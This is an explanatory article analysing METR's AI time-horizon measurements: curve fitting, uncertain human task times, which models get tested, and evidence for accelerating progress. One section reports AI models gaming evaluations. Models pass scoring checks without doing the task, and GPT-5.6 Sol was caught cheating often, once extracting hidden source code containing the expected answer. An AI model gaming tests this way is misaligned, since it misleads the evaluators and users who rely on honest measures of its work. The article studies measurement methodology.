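The standard method can produce a shorter time horizon for a model when the model's results improve. As a check, METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

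This happens because the logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task. When the model does fail one, the fitting program flattens the whole curve to give that failure a higher probability. The flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has few long tasks to constrain it. A careless mistake on a one-minute task can therefore raise the model's estimated success rate on day-long tasks. With the short failures removed, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

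To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to a model's other results, and checked how well it predicted that model's results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. METR's published method gives each model its own steepness, which apparently adds more noise than information.

#### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

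Nguyen and Fithian took this shared steepness as their starting point and questioned a different assumption. METR's curve implies that doubling a task's length always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this with a flexible function $f$, which the data can bend as long as it never falls:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is model $j$'s chance of success on tasks of human length $t$, and $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability. The function $f$ is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. METR had tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model. Nguyen and Fithian use a single $f$ for all 26 models, so each model's results help estimate it.

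Their other model uses item-response theory, which psychologists developed to jointly estimate the difficulty of test questions and the ability of test-takers. The model gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ. It also accounts for tasks in the same family being similar and for repeated attempts tending to have the same outcome.

To see whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families into five groups. They fitted the statistical models on four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. Both of their models beat the shared-steepness curve on all 12 measures used to score the predictions. The improvement came mainly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, it could have been due to chance, so the evidence comes from pooling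 them.

The fitted $f$ is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so METR's 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than its 2-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This changes some horizons substantially. The new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals for a few models of GPT-4's generation, but they nearly match METR's estimates for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

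The flat stretch may also help explain why the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell so much when METR changed its tasks. Both horizons are in this range, and where a straight line cuts through a bend depends on how many tasks lie on each side. These two models matter for the measured rate of progress because they come early in the period since 2023. Calculated from only the end points, the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 172 days with the old horizons and 151 with the new ones. If only GPT-4's horizon had changed, it would have been 155 days. Most of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, not from a higher one for Claude Opus 4.5.

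Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of ability, $\alpha_j$. METR's horizons matched the rescaled abilities almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons. METR's chart may therefore record AI's general ability on the suite well, even where its units, minutes of human work, are misleading. Longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, which a straight line would hide.

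### How long do the tasks really take?

METR treats each task's human time as exact when it fits the curves, although these times are uncertain. It estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example. The contributor wrote an easy and a hard version of the same task, and METR's data listed the easy one at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

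ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis allowed for this uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times hardly changed, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Ordinary uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

The one bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for is that stronger engineers may have done the harder tasks. This would make AI progress look slower on METR's chart than it really is. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. The slower group would have needed 16 hours for the same tasks. A measured rise in the horizon from one hour to eight, which is three doublings, would then really be a rise from one hour to 16, or four doublings. The measured doubling time would be a third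 too long. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

The same error matters much less over a longer period. Since GPT-2, whose horizon was at most a few seconds, the best models' horizons have doubled at least about 14 times, and one extra doubling would change the average doubling time by only about 7%. Kwa's note for METR uses this argument to defend the long-run trend. But it also cites his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

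Random errors in the human times, by contrast, probably inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. A task can be among the longest in the suite because it really is long or because its estimate is too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter on average than METR's figures suggest. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This kind of extrapolation is very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

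The table shows how much difference these choices make for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Treatment of the data | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The row for private tasks works as a leave-out test, because it drops the 34 tasks whose descriptions are public. Dropping them changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10% for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 86–100% of its attempts at four of these tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on none of its attempts at one of them and on a quarter to a half of its attempts at the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found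 no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the model is just very good at optimisation problems like these.

All four horizons are inside METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so none of them contradicts the published result. But they make a large difference to estimates of recent progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out about a year later. The standard horizon implies a doubling time of about 3.2 months between the two. At 7 hours 38 minutes it would be 3.9 months, and at 5 hours 20 minutes it would be 4.7. (This keeps the older model's horizon fixed, which is reasonable because the adjustments changed earlier models much less.)

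### What if a model cheats?

Models sometimes pass the scoring program's checks without doing the task. METR can reduce this by repairing or dropping tasks where this is easy to do, as it did in January 2026, but it still has to decide how to count the cases it finds.

Suppose that a model attempts a set of two-hour tasks. It solves 50% of them honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the remaining 30%. With $\beta = 1$, its horizon depends on the rule for cheating:

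| Attempts with cheating count as | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 70% | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Nothing (left out) | 62.5% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Failures | 50% | 2 hours |

When a model cheats on some attempts, counting those attempts as failures makes sense for measuring how often a user gets finished work, but it may understate what the model could do if it had to work honestly. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is too generous if it mostly cheats when it is stuck. Counting them as successes gives an upper limit, but is hard to defend as a measure of useful work.

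If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the choice of rule for scoring cheating also affects the doubling time. Developers should publish the horizon under each rule so that readers can see how much the result depends on that choice.

### A different definition of the horizon

A 50% success rate is a convention, and people don't succeed at every task either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the fixed 50% with the success rate of METR's human testers, so that a model's horizon is the longest task length at which it is more reliable than the testers. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

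The difference is much larger than anything produced by a new curve or a new set of tasks. To see where it could come from, suppose that the success curves of models and people are both logistic, with steepness $\beta_m$ and $\beta_h$, and that the models' curve is steeper. If a model's 50% horizon doubles while both steepnesses stay the same, the point where the two curves cross moves by a factor of

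$$2^{\,\beta_m/(\beta_m-\beta_h)}$$

When the human and model curves are almost equally steep, they cross at a shallow angle, so a small improvement by the model moves the crossing point a long way. If the human curve is 72% as steep as the models', the exponent is about 3.6. That alone would shorten a doubling time of 6.8 months to 1.9 months.

The new definition is reasonable in principle, but its result depends heavily on how quickly people's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR's data on this are poor. Many of its testers gave up on long tasks for reasons that had little to do with how hard the tasks were. If more suitable people had attempted those tasks, human success would have fallen more slowly with length, and the doubling time on this definition would have been longer. The 1.9-month doubling time is therefore weak evidence that METR underestimates progress.

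### Which claims held up?

The finding that AI's horizons on METR's kind of task have grown exponentially is robust to different curves, a substantial change of tasks and large errors in the human times. Several of the people who tested it were looking for faults. The long-run doubling time of about seven months also held up well, if we keep METR's definition of the horizon.

Doubling times for shorter periods are less stable. The doubling time since 2023 changed by a fifth when METR changed its tasks. The latest models' horizons depend so much on a few long tasks that the recent doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from three to five months. An individual model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of two or more, so a 20% lead is weak evidence that one model has overtaken another.

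In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss fitted four different trends to the data from the 228-task suite. The trends fitted about equally well and agreed about the past, but diverged strongly afterwards. Anyone forecasting when AI will manage month-long tasks therefore has to choose among them on grounds other than METR's results.

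## Which model versions must a trend include?

A trend line depends on which models are tested as well as on the tasks, so METR's trend could be wrong even if its task suite were a perfect sample of real work. The other half of the complaint against METR is that it tests almost only newly released proprietary models.

### Which models METR has measured

METR estimated horizons for 33 models on its original suite. The table lists most of these, plus the models METR had added by September 2026.

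| Developer | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (two versions), GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | GPT-2, gpt-oss-120b |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | |
| xAI | Grok 4 | |
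| DeepSeek | | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Alibaba | | Several Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | | Kimi K2 Thinking |

The complaint that METR leaves out open-weight models is wrong about the chart as a whole, but it fits the recent record quite well. METR has measured open-weight models from four developers, including GPT-2, the chart's first point. The last open-weight model in METR's update log is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, and the eight new models added from December 2025 to May 2026 are all closed.

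METR plots each model by its release date, so it can extend the trend line by testing new models as they come out. This isn't a fault in itself, and METR needs to retest older models only when it changes the test.

METR says it has limited capacity and prioritises evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. One evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, because the software often breaks and people have to review suspected cheating.

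Before METR can test an open-weight model, it has to find a company that runs the model correctly and stores none of the data, because many of the tasks are private. This extra step could explain part of the shortage of open-weight models without any preference for proprietary ones, but the chart still contains little recent evidence about open models.

METR's policy is to publish a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. This is a good safeguard against choosing models by their results, except that METR decides whether it can stand behind an estimate after seeing it. In June 2026, METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. It had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent software. In one task,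 the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Caution about such a result is reasonable, but if METR doubts surprisingly high horizons more readily than surprisingly low ones, its published horizons will tend to be too low.

### Why METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models

When METR introduced its larger suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. METR gives three reasons:

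- Some models were no longer publicly available.
- GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the software through which a model uses tools.
- Some models were so far from the frontier at release that they were unlikely to change the trend.

METR counts 17 of the 33 models on the old suite as state of the art, and 11 of the 14 on the new one. The number of models not counted as state of the art fell from 16 to 3.

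A trend in the best available model can leave out weak releases, because a poor new model doesn't make the best one worse, but a trend in the typical release must include them. Suppose developers release one model this year, with a one-hour horizon, and four next year, with horizons of 1, 1, 2 and 8 hours. The best horizon grows eightfold, while the median grows only from 1 hour to 1.5. The median matters more to a company that mostly uses cheap models.

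Withdrawn models leave gaps at the start of the trend line, because companies usually retire their oldest models first. A missing model there affects the slope much more than one missing from the middle.

METR found that the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. It calculated the two figures from different but overlapping sets of models, though that difference probably didn't cause the drop. As a rough check, a straight-line fit to the seven models for which METR lists both horizons gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old horizons and 138 with the new, which is about the same proportional drop.

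### Joining old and new measurements

For the trend since 2019, METR combined new horizons with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from the change in measurement.

The change matters most where the two sets meet. When METR changed the suite, the first GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-3.5's stayed the same. This shrank the gap between the two models by about 0.6 doublings and made growth after GPT-4 look correspondingly faster. METR reports that the combined trend is slightly less straight than the old one, and combining the two sets may be part of the reason.

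Running the early models on the new tasks might not have changed their horizons much. All 73 added tasks come from HCAST, and GPT-3 had failed every HCAST task METR gave it.

Copying horizons from old announcements can also distort a trend, because METR corrected its horizons in March 2026. The correction shortened recent models' horizons the most, so comparing an uncorrected 2025 horizon with a corrected 2026 one will make progress look too slow.

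### How record-setters exaggerate progress

A chart of the best models usually shows those that set a record when they came out. A model can set a record because it is better than its predecessors or because its measurement happened to be too high. Plotting only the records therefore favours measurements that are too high.

Suppose five companies each release a model with a true horizon of two hours. According to Kwa's note for METR, the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. If the five errors were independent, the highest measurement would on average be about 0.58 doublings too high, making the record about three hours.

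The real effect is smaller because the models attempt the same tasks, so much of their error is shared. If three quarters of the variance is shared, the record in this example is about 2 hours 27 minutes.

This excess would not affect the measured doubling time if it stayed constant, but it grows as more models compete for the record. With the same errors, it would be 0.14 doublings for two equally good models and 0.41 for twelve. If the field grew from two to twelve such models in a year and the true doubling time was four months, the measured one would be about 3.7 months. If the same growth took six years, the error would be negligible.

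Some models set a record by too small a margin to mean anything. On the new suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.6 minutes, six seconds longer than the March version's 3.5 minutes.

Faulty tests can also produce record scores. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment was apparently misconfigured and contained the code's later history, so the model could read the existing solutions. Faults that lower scores are just as much of a problem, but they attract less attention because they never produce a record.

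An evaluator can avoid most of this by choosing models before seeing their results, for example by including each developer's most expensive general model. Another way is to split the task families in half, use one half to decide which models set records, and plot those models' horizons on the other half, since luck on the first half should not carry over to the second.

### When a developer can choose among versions

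The clearest documented case of selecting versions is on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that AI companies often cite. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test several private variants before a release and have only the best score published. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

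Even if the variants are equally good, the highest of 27 independent scores is, on average, about two standard errors above the true value. If the variants differ, the company can also pick the one that Chatbot Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best at other tasks.

Singh and colleagues also found that proprietary models appeared in more comparisons and that the website removed fewer of these models. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on such data produced relative gains of up to 112% on Arena-style questions.

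The platform's operators disputed the analysis. They said any developer could submit models for testing, so the process wasn't unfair just because one company submitted more than another. They also said it makes no sense to show scores for models the public can't use.

The second point is valid for someone choosing a chatbot, but neither reply deals with the bias. Selection can inflate a score even if every company has the same right to select. Collecting new votes on the chosen variant after its release, and ignoring the earlier ones, would remove the inflation due to luck but not the advantage of choosing a variant to suit the voters.

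METR's publication rule gives developers less room for this, since METR decides which public models to measure. But METR isn't completely independent of the developers. OpenAI required review and approval of METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). Neither arrangement shows that a developer suppressed a result.

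Including unreleased versions can also change a trend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold, while an Anthropic model's documentation put it at 1.7-fold, and the figures differed because METR included unreleased models.

### The same model under different conditions

#### Scaffolds

A language model can't edit files or run programs by itself. It needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, returns their output and lets it take the next step. A horizon therefore measures a model and its scaffold together.

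Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to The Decoder. On a time-horizon test with $\beta = 1$, a 15-point rise from 55% to 70% on tasks of one length would nearly double the horizon. If horizons double every four months, someone who switched scaffolds between two models could mistake the effect of the switch for almost four months of progress.

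METR's own experience is more reassuring, since switching testing software hardly changed the horizons on its new suite. But on the old tasks, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old software. METR considers this reasonable evidence that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts.

METR chooses a scaffold for each new model by trying it on a small separate set of tasks, and adjusts the scaffold if the model fails for spurious reasons. This prevents an unsuitable scaffold from making a good model look bad, but a rising trend line then includes improvements in scaffolds as well as models. An evaluator could publish one line that uses the same simple scaffold for all models and a second that uses the best scaffold for each, so readers could see how much of the progress came from the models.

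#### Reasoning effort and token budgets

Many current models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Evaluators also limit how many tokens (pieces of text) a model may process and write during a task. If evaluators test a newer model at its highest reasoning setting and give it ten times an older model's token limit, the extra computation may explain part of its lead.

Giving every model the same budget doesn't settle which versions a trend should include, because older models often can't use a large budget. Kwa and colleagues sorted samples of failed attempts and found that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating failed actions in 12 of 31. A larger budget would mostly have let it repeat them more often. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures but gave up too early in 16, which different instructions might have helped prevent.

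The right budget depends on the claim. Evaluators should give each model as much as it can use if the trend is meant to show what the best models can do at any price, and METR checks whether the models it tests had enough. A trend in what users get for their money needs a fixed budget in dollars. Publishing the tokens and cost of each attempt would let readers see which kind of trend the results support.

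#### Hosting companies

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the same one. Epoch AI tested one such model, GLM-4.6, through 15 companies on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The Decoder reports accuracy of around 80% with some companies and below 40% with others. The causes included empty or cut-off answers and settings that the companies passed on incorrectly.

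Epoch also found that companies tend to run newer models less reliably than established ones. A test soon after release could therefore understate the ability of an open-weight model more than that of a proprietary one, which its own developer usually runs. If evaluators don't check for this, open models will seem further behind than they are.

### Changed and retired models

A name such as "GPT-4" may refer to several models. On METR's old suite, the November 2023 version had a horizon 57% longer than the March version, but on the new suite their horizons were almost equal. If a chart gives only the family name, readers can't tell which version was tested, and someone who repeats the test later under the same name may get different results even with the same tasks.

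Developers also supply special versions. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a variant called "railfree". METR labels its result for Claude Mythos Preview "early". An evaluator should record the exact version, the test date and the company that ran the model. If a proprietary service doesn't offer fixed versions, the evaluator can repeat a few dozen tasks every month to see whether the model has changed.

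Once a developer switches off a closed model, outsiders can't run it on a new suite. This had already happened to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when Kwa and colleagues did the original study. They substituted davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertised as performing equally well, and plotted them at the original models' release dates. If the replacements were better than the originals, the early horizons are too long and METR's trend is too slow. METR ran an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview on its new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models, but only with its old testing software.

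An evaluator can run the same open-weight model on every future suite, as long as somebody keeps a copy of the files. That makes open-weight models useful for checking a trend, even if nobody cares about their own scores.

### A reporting standard

Evaluators who claim a trend should publish their rule for including models before testing them, such as "every developer's most capable public model, tested within 60 days of release". If they can't run that many tests, they can pick at random from the eligible models. They should separately define which models count toward the trend line, since a chart may show many that don't count toward it.

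The evaluator should then list every eligible release and what happened to it. For METR, part of the list might look like this:

| Model | Status |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Horizon carried over from the old suite |
| GPT-3 | Retired; horizon from a replacement, carried over from the old suite |
| GPT-5.5 | No horizon published by September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tested; result depends heavily on the treatment of cheating |
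| Claude Opus 5.5 | Capability testing on five tasks, one of them a contest in training a small language model quickly |

Such a list shows whether missing models cluster among open-weight releases or at one end of the trend. The last entry shows why labelling a model "tested" isn't enough, because a result on five tasks can't simply extend a trend line based on 228 tasks.

When the suite changes, the evaluator should run some models on both versions, and these bridging models should cover the full range of ability. In METR's comparison, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by about half on average, while those of the five stronger models measured on both suites, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, rose by about 23%. A conversion factor taken only from the stronger models would therefore have raised the early models' horizons instead of lowering them. At least some of the bridging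 models for each new suite should have open weights, so that they are still available for the next one.

Open and closed models should have separate trend lines. Suppose open models are two doublings behind closed ones, and they make up half of the tested models one year and none the next. That change in the mix alone would raise the average horizon by one doubling.

The trend line for open models may be too uncertain to support many conclusions, and *How to game the METR plot* lists progress in open versus closed models among the things people shouldn't judge from 14 tasks. Suppose two open models came out ten months apart and the newer one's horizon is four times as long. If the 95% margin on that comparison is one doubling either way, the doubling time could be anywhere from about three to ten months. Testing more open models would narrow this range only up to a point, because they would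 all attempt the same tasks.

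## How much history does a claim of acceleration need?

A claim that AI progress has sped up compares two rates, and each rate depends on where the record starts and ends. In its January 2026 table, METR gives doubling times from three starting points, on both its old suite and its new one:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Doublings a year, 228 tasks |
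|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old horizons before 2023) | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 4.1 |

A later start date gives a faster rate on either suite, so the change of tasks can't fully explain the increase. The start date also affects the rate more than the choice of suite does. Moving it from 2019 to 2024 more than doubles the rate on the new tasks, while switching suites changes the rate since 2024 by less than a quarter.

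The choice greatly affects forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is about five doublings short of a working month. At the three rates for the new suite, models would reach month-long tasks about 32, 22 or 15 months after Opus 4.5's release.

The three periods overlap because all of them include the models of 2024 and 2025. If growth did speed up, the 196-day figure is an average that describes neither the slow period nor the fast one. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 on the new tasks, but none for the trend since 2024, which is based on the shortest record.

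### Choosing a starting date

An evaluator can justify a later start with a reason that doesn't come from the horizons themselves. METR compared its two suites from 2023 on because it had no results on the new tasks for older models. A known change in how companies build models is also a good reason. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and someone forecasting next year's models could reasonably leave out earlier models.

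Trying several start dates and reporting the steepest trend is cherry-picking. People can do this unintentionally, because the end of a flat stretch on a chart looks like a natural place to begin. On METR's new suite, the doubling time is 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. Part of the difference may be that only the earlier start includes the flat stretch between the two GPT-4 versions.

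Evaluators can publish the growth rate for every plausible start date, with an interval for each. If the rate climbs gradually as the start date moves later, that suggests growth really sped up. If it changes abruptly when one model drops out of the data, the result depends on that model.

### How uncertain is a slope?

On METR's logarithmic scale, the rate of progress is the slope of a straight line, in doublings a year. If the models' distances from the line are independent, the standard error of the slope is

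$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the residual spread, the typical distance of a model from the line. The term $t_i$ is the release date of model $i$ in years, and $\bar{t}$ is the average release date. Dates far from the average make the denominator large and the error small.

Suppose that the true rate is three doublings a year and the residual spread is 0.6 doublings, so that a typical model is about 50% above or a third below the line. The table shows the 95% interval around the true rate when the releases are evenly spaced:

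| Models | Period | 95% interval, doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One year | 0.6 to 5.4 |
| 14 | One year | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| 5 | Three years | 2.2 to 3.8 |
| 14 | Three years | 2.6 to 3.4 |

With five models over one year, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 months. With 14 models over three years, the range narrows to between 3.5 and 4.6 months. The length of the record matters more than the number of models, and five models over three years give a better estimate than 14 models over one year.

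An acceleration is a difference between two slopes, so its error combines the errors of both. Suppose that an evaluator has 14 models over the three years before a supposed break and one new model every three months after it. If the residual spread is 0.6 doublings in both periods, the margins are:

| Record after the break | Models after the break | 95% margin on the change in rate, doublings a year |
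|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3 | ±3.7 |
| One year | 5 | ±1.7 |
| 18 months | 7 | ±1.0 |
| Two years | 9 | ±0.7 |

Six months of data would usually be too little to detect a real increase from three doublings a year to six. A year would be enough to show that progress had sped up, but the new rate could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.6 times the old one. A 1.5-fold acceleration would typically take about 18 months to detect.

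### Errors that the formula leaves out

The formula treats each model's error as independent, but all the models attempt the same tasks. A constant error in the estimated task lengths leaves the trend intact, but an error that grows with task length distorts it. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks were double the true lengths, and the best models reached those tasks within one year, a year with three real doublings would appear to have four. Testing more models on the same tasks would not remove the extra doubling.

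The formula also assumes that nobody used the data to choose the break date. Suppose nothing changed, but a researcher looks for a break at ten dates, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. The tests share data, so the actual chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

Saturation causes problems for the newest models' horizons, which are at the end of the trend line. In the example with five models in a year, an error of one doubling in the last model's horizon changes the slope by 0.8 doublings a year. That horizon is also usually the least certain. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on METR's old suite and 2.3 times on the new one, even though METR had more than doubled the number of long tasks.

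A combined trend can also speed up when none of its parts do. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this in AI companies' revenue. Their total revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Similarly, a chart of the best models can bend upward when a developer that started late but improves faster overtakes the leader, even if neither company has sped up.

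### Epoch's break in 2024

In a break test, a researcher compares a straight line with one that changes slope. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found such a change in its Epoch Capabilities Index and dated it to April 2024. After that date, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) describes a more thorough test on four measures: the index, METR's 50% horizon on the new suite, a combined mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, including a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several curves that steepen continuously. They allowed a bend only if it improved the fit enough to justify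 the extra parameters, using a standard criterion called BIC.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so they judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to only the early models and measured its prediction error on models released in the next six months, a horizon they had chosen in advance. They then added one more model to the data and repeated the process until the end of the record. They also checked whether leaving out any single model changed which curve predicted best, and repeated the whole test with different rules for including models. One version filled in the days between releases, so that a year with many releases wouldn't look like a year of fast progress.

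Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The line for reasoning models had a one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise rate. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

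Tying the break to a kind of model leaves less room for choosing a convenient date, though Epoch concedes the distinction isn't clean. The fitted date, April 2024, is five months before o1-preview and may be earlier than the event that caused the change. When the two halves of a bent line have to meet, the line can follow a sudden jump only by starting to climb before it.

The faster rate has lasted. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimates that its index has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15. This is better evidence than the original fit, because the later models did not affect the choice of break. But the data show one acceleration in 2024 and no clear second one in 2026.

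Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that this acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He thinks AI companies may have been scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, which would make the fast period temporary. The three measures that showed acceleration also focus on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

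### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study is about a later acceleration at a single company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined the company's internal data, including benchmark scores, training compute and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews, according to the report as quoted by thezvi. Their main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

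Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. AP quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval, as it should be, because the interval doesn't account for doubts about the index or the baseline. Some METR researchers disagreed about how to read the evidence.

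METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models. Almost every version gave around double the earlier rate, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covered the study on its podcast, so the result is unlikely to depend on one benchmark or model. All the versions still rely on tasks that are easy to grade, so they can't show whether progress on messier work has sped up.

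#### Which baseline?

According to Infobae, another limitation METR names is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If progress in that period was a fifth below the normal rate, recent progress would be only about 1.5 times the normal rate.

Anthropic's own safety policy has a stricter baseline. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Comparing with the fastest earlier rate prevents a slow year from making the present look exceptional.

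Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The benchmark scores are too imprecise to confirm this or rule it out, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to both sides of two. Anthropic said in its August risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours, so the statement was barely true. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

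#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and state which ones depended on missing evidence, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

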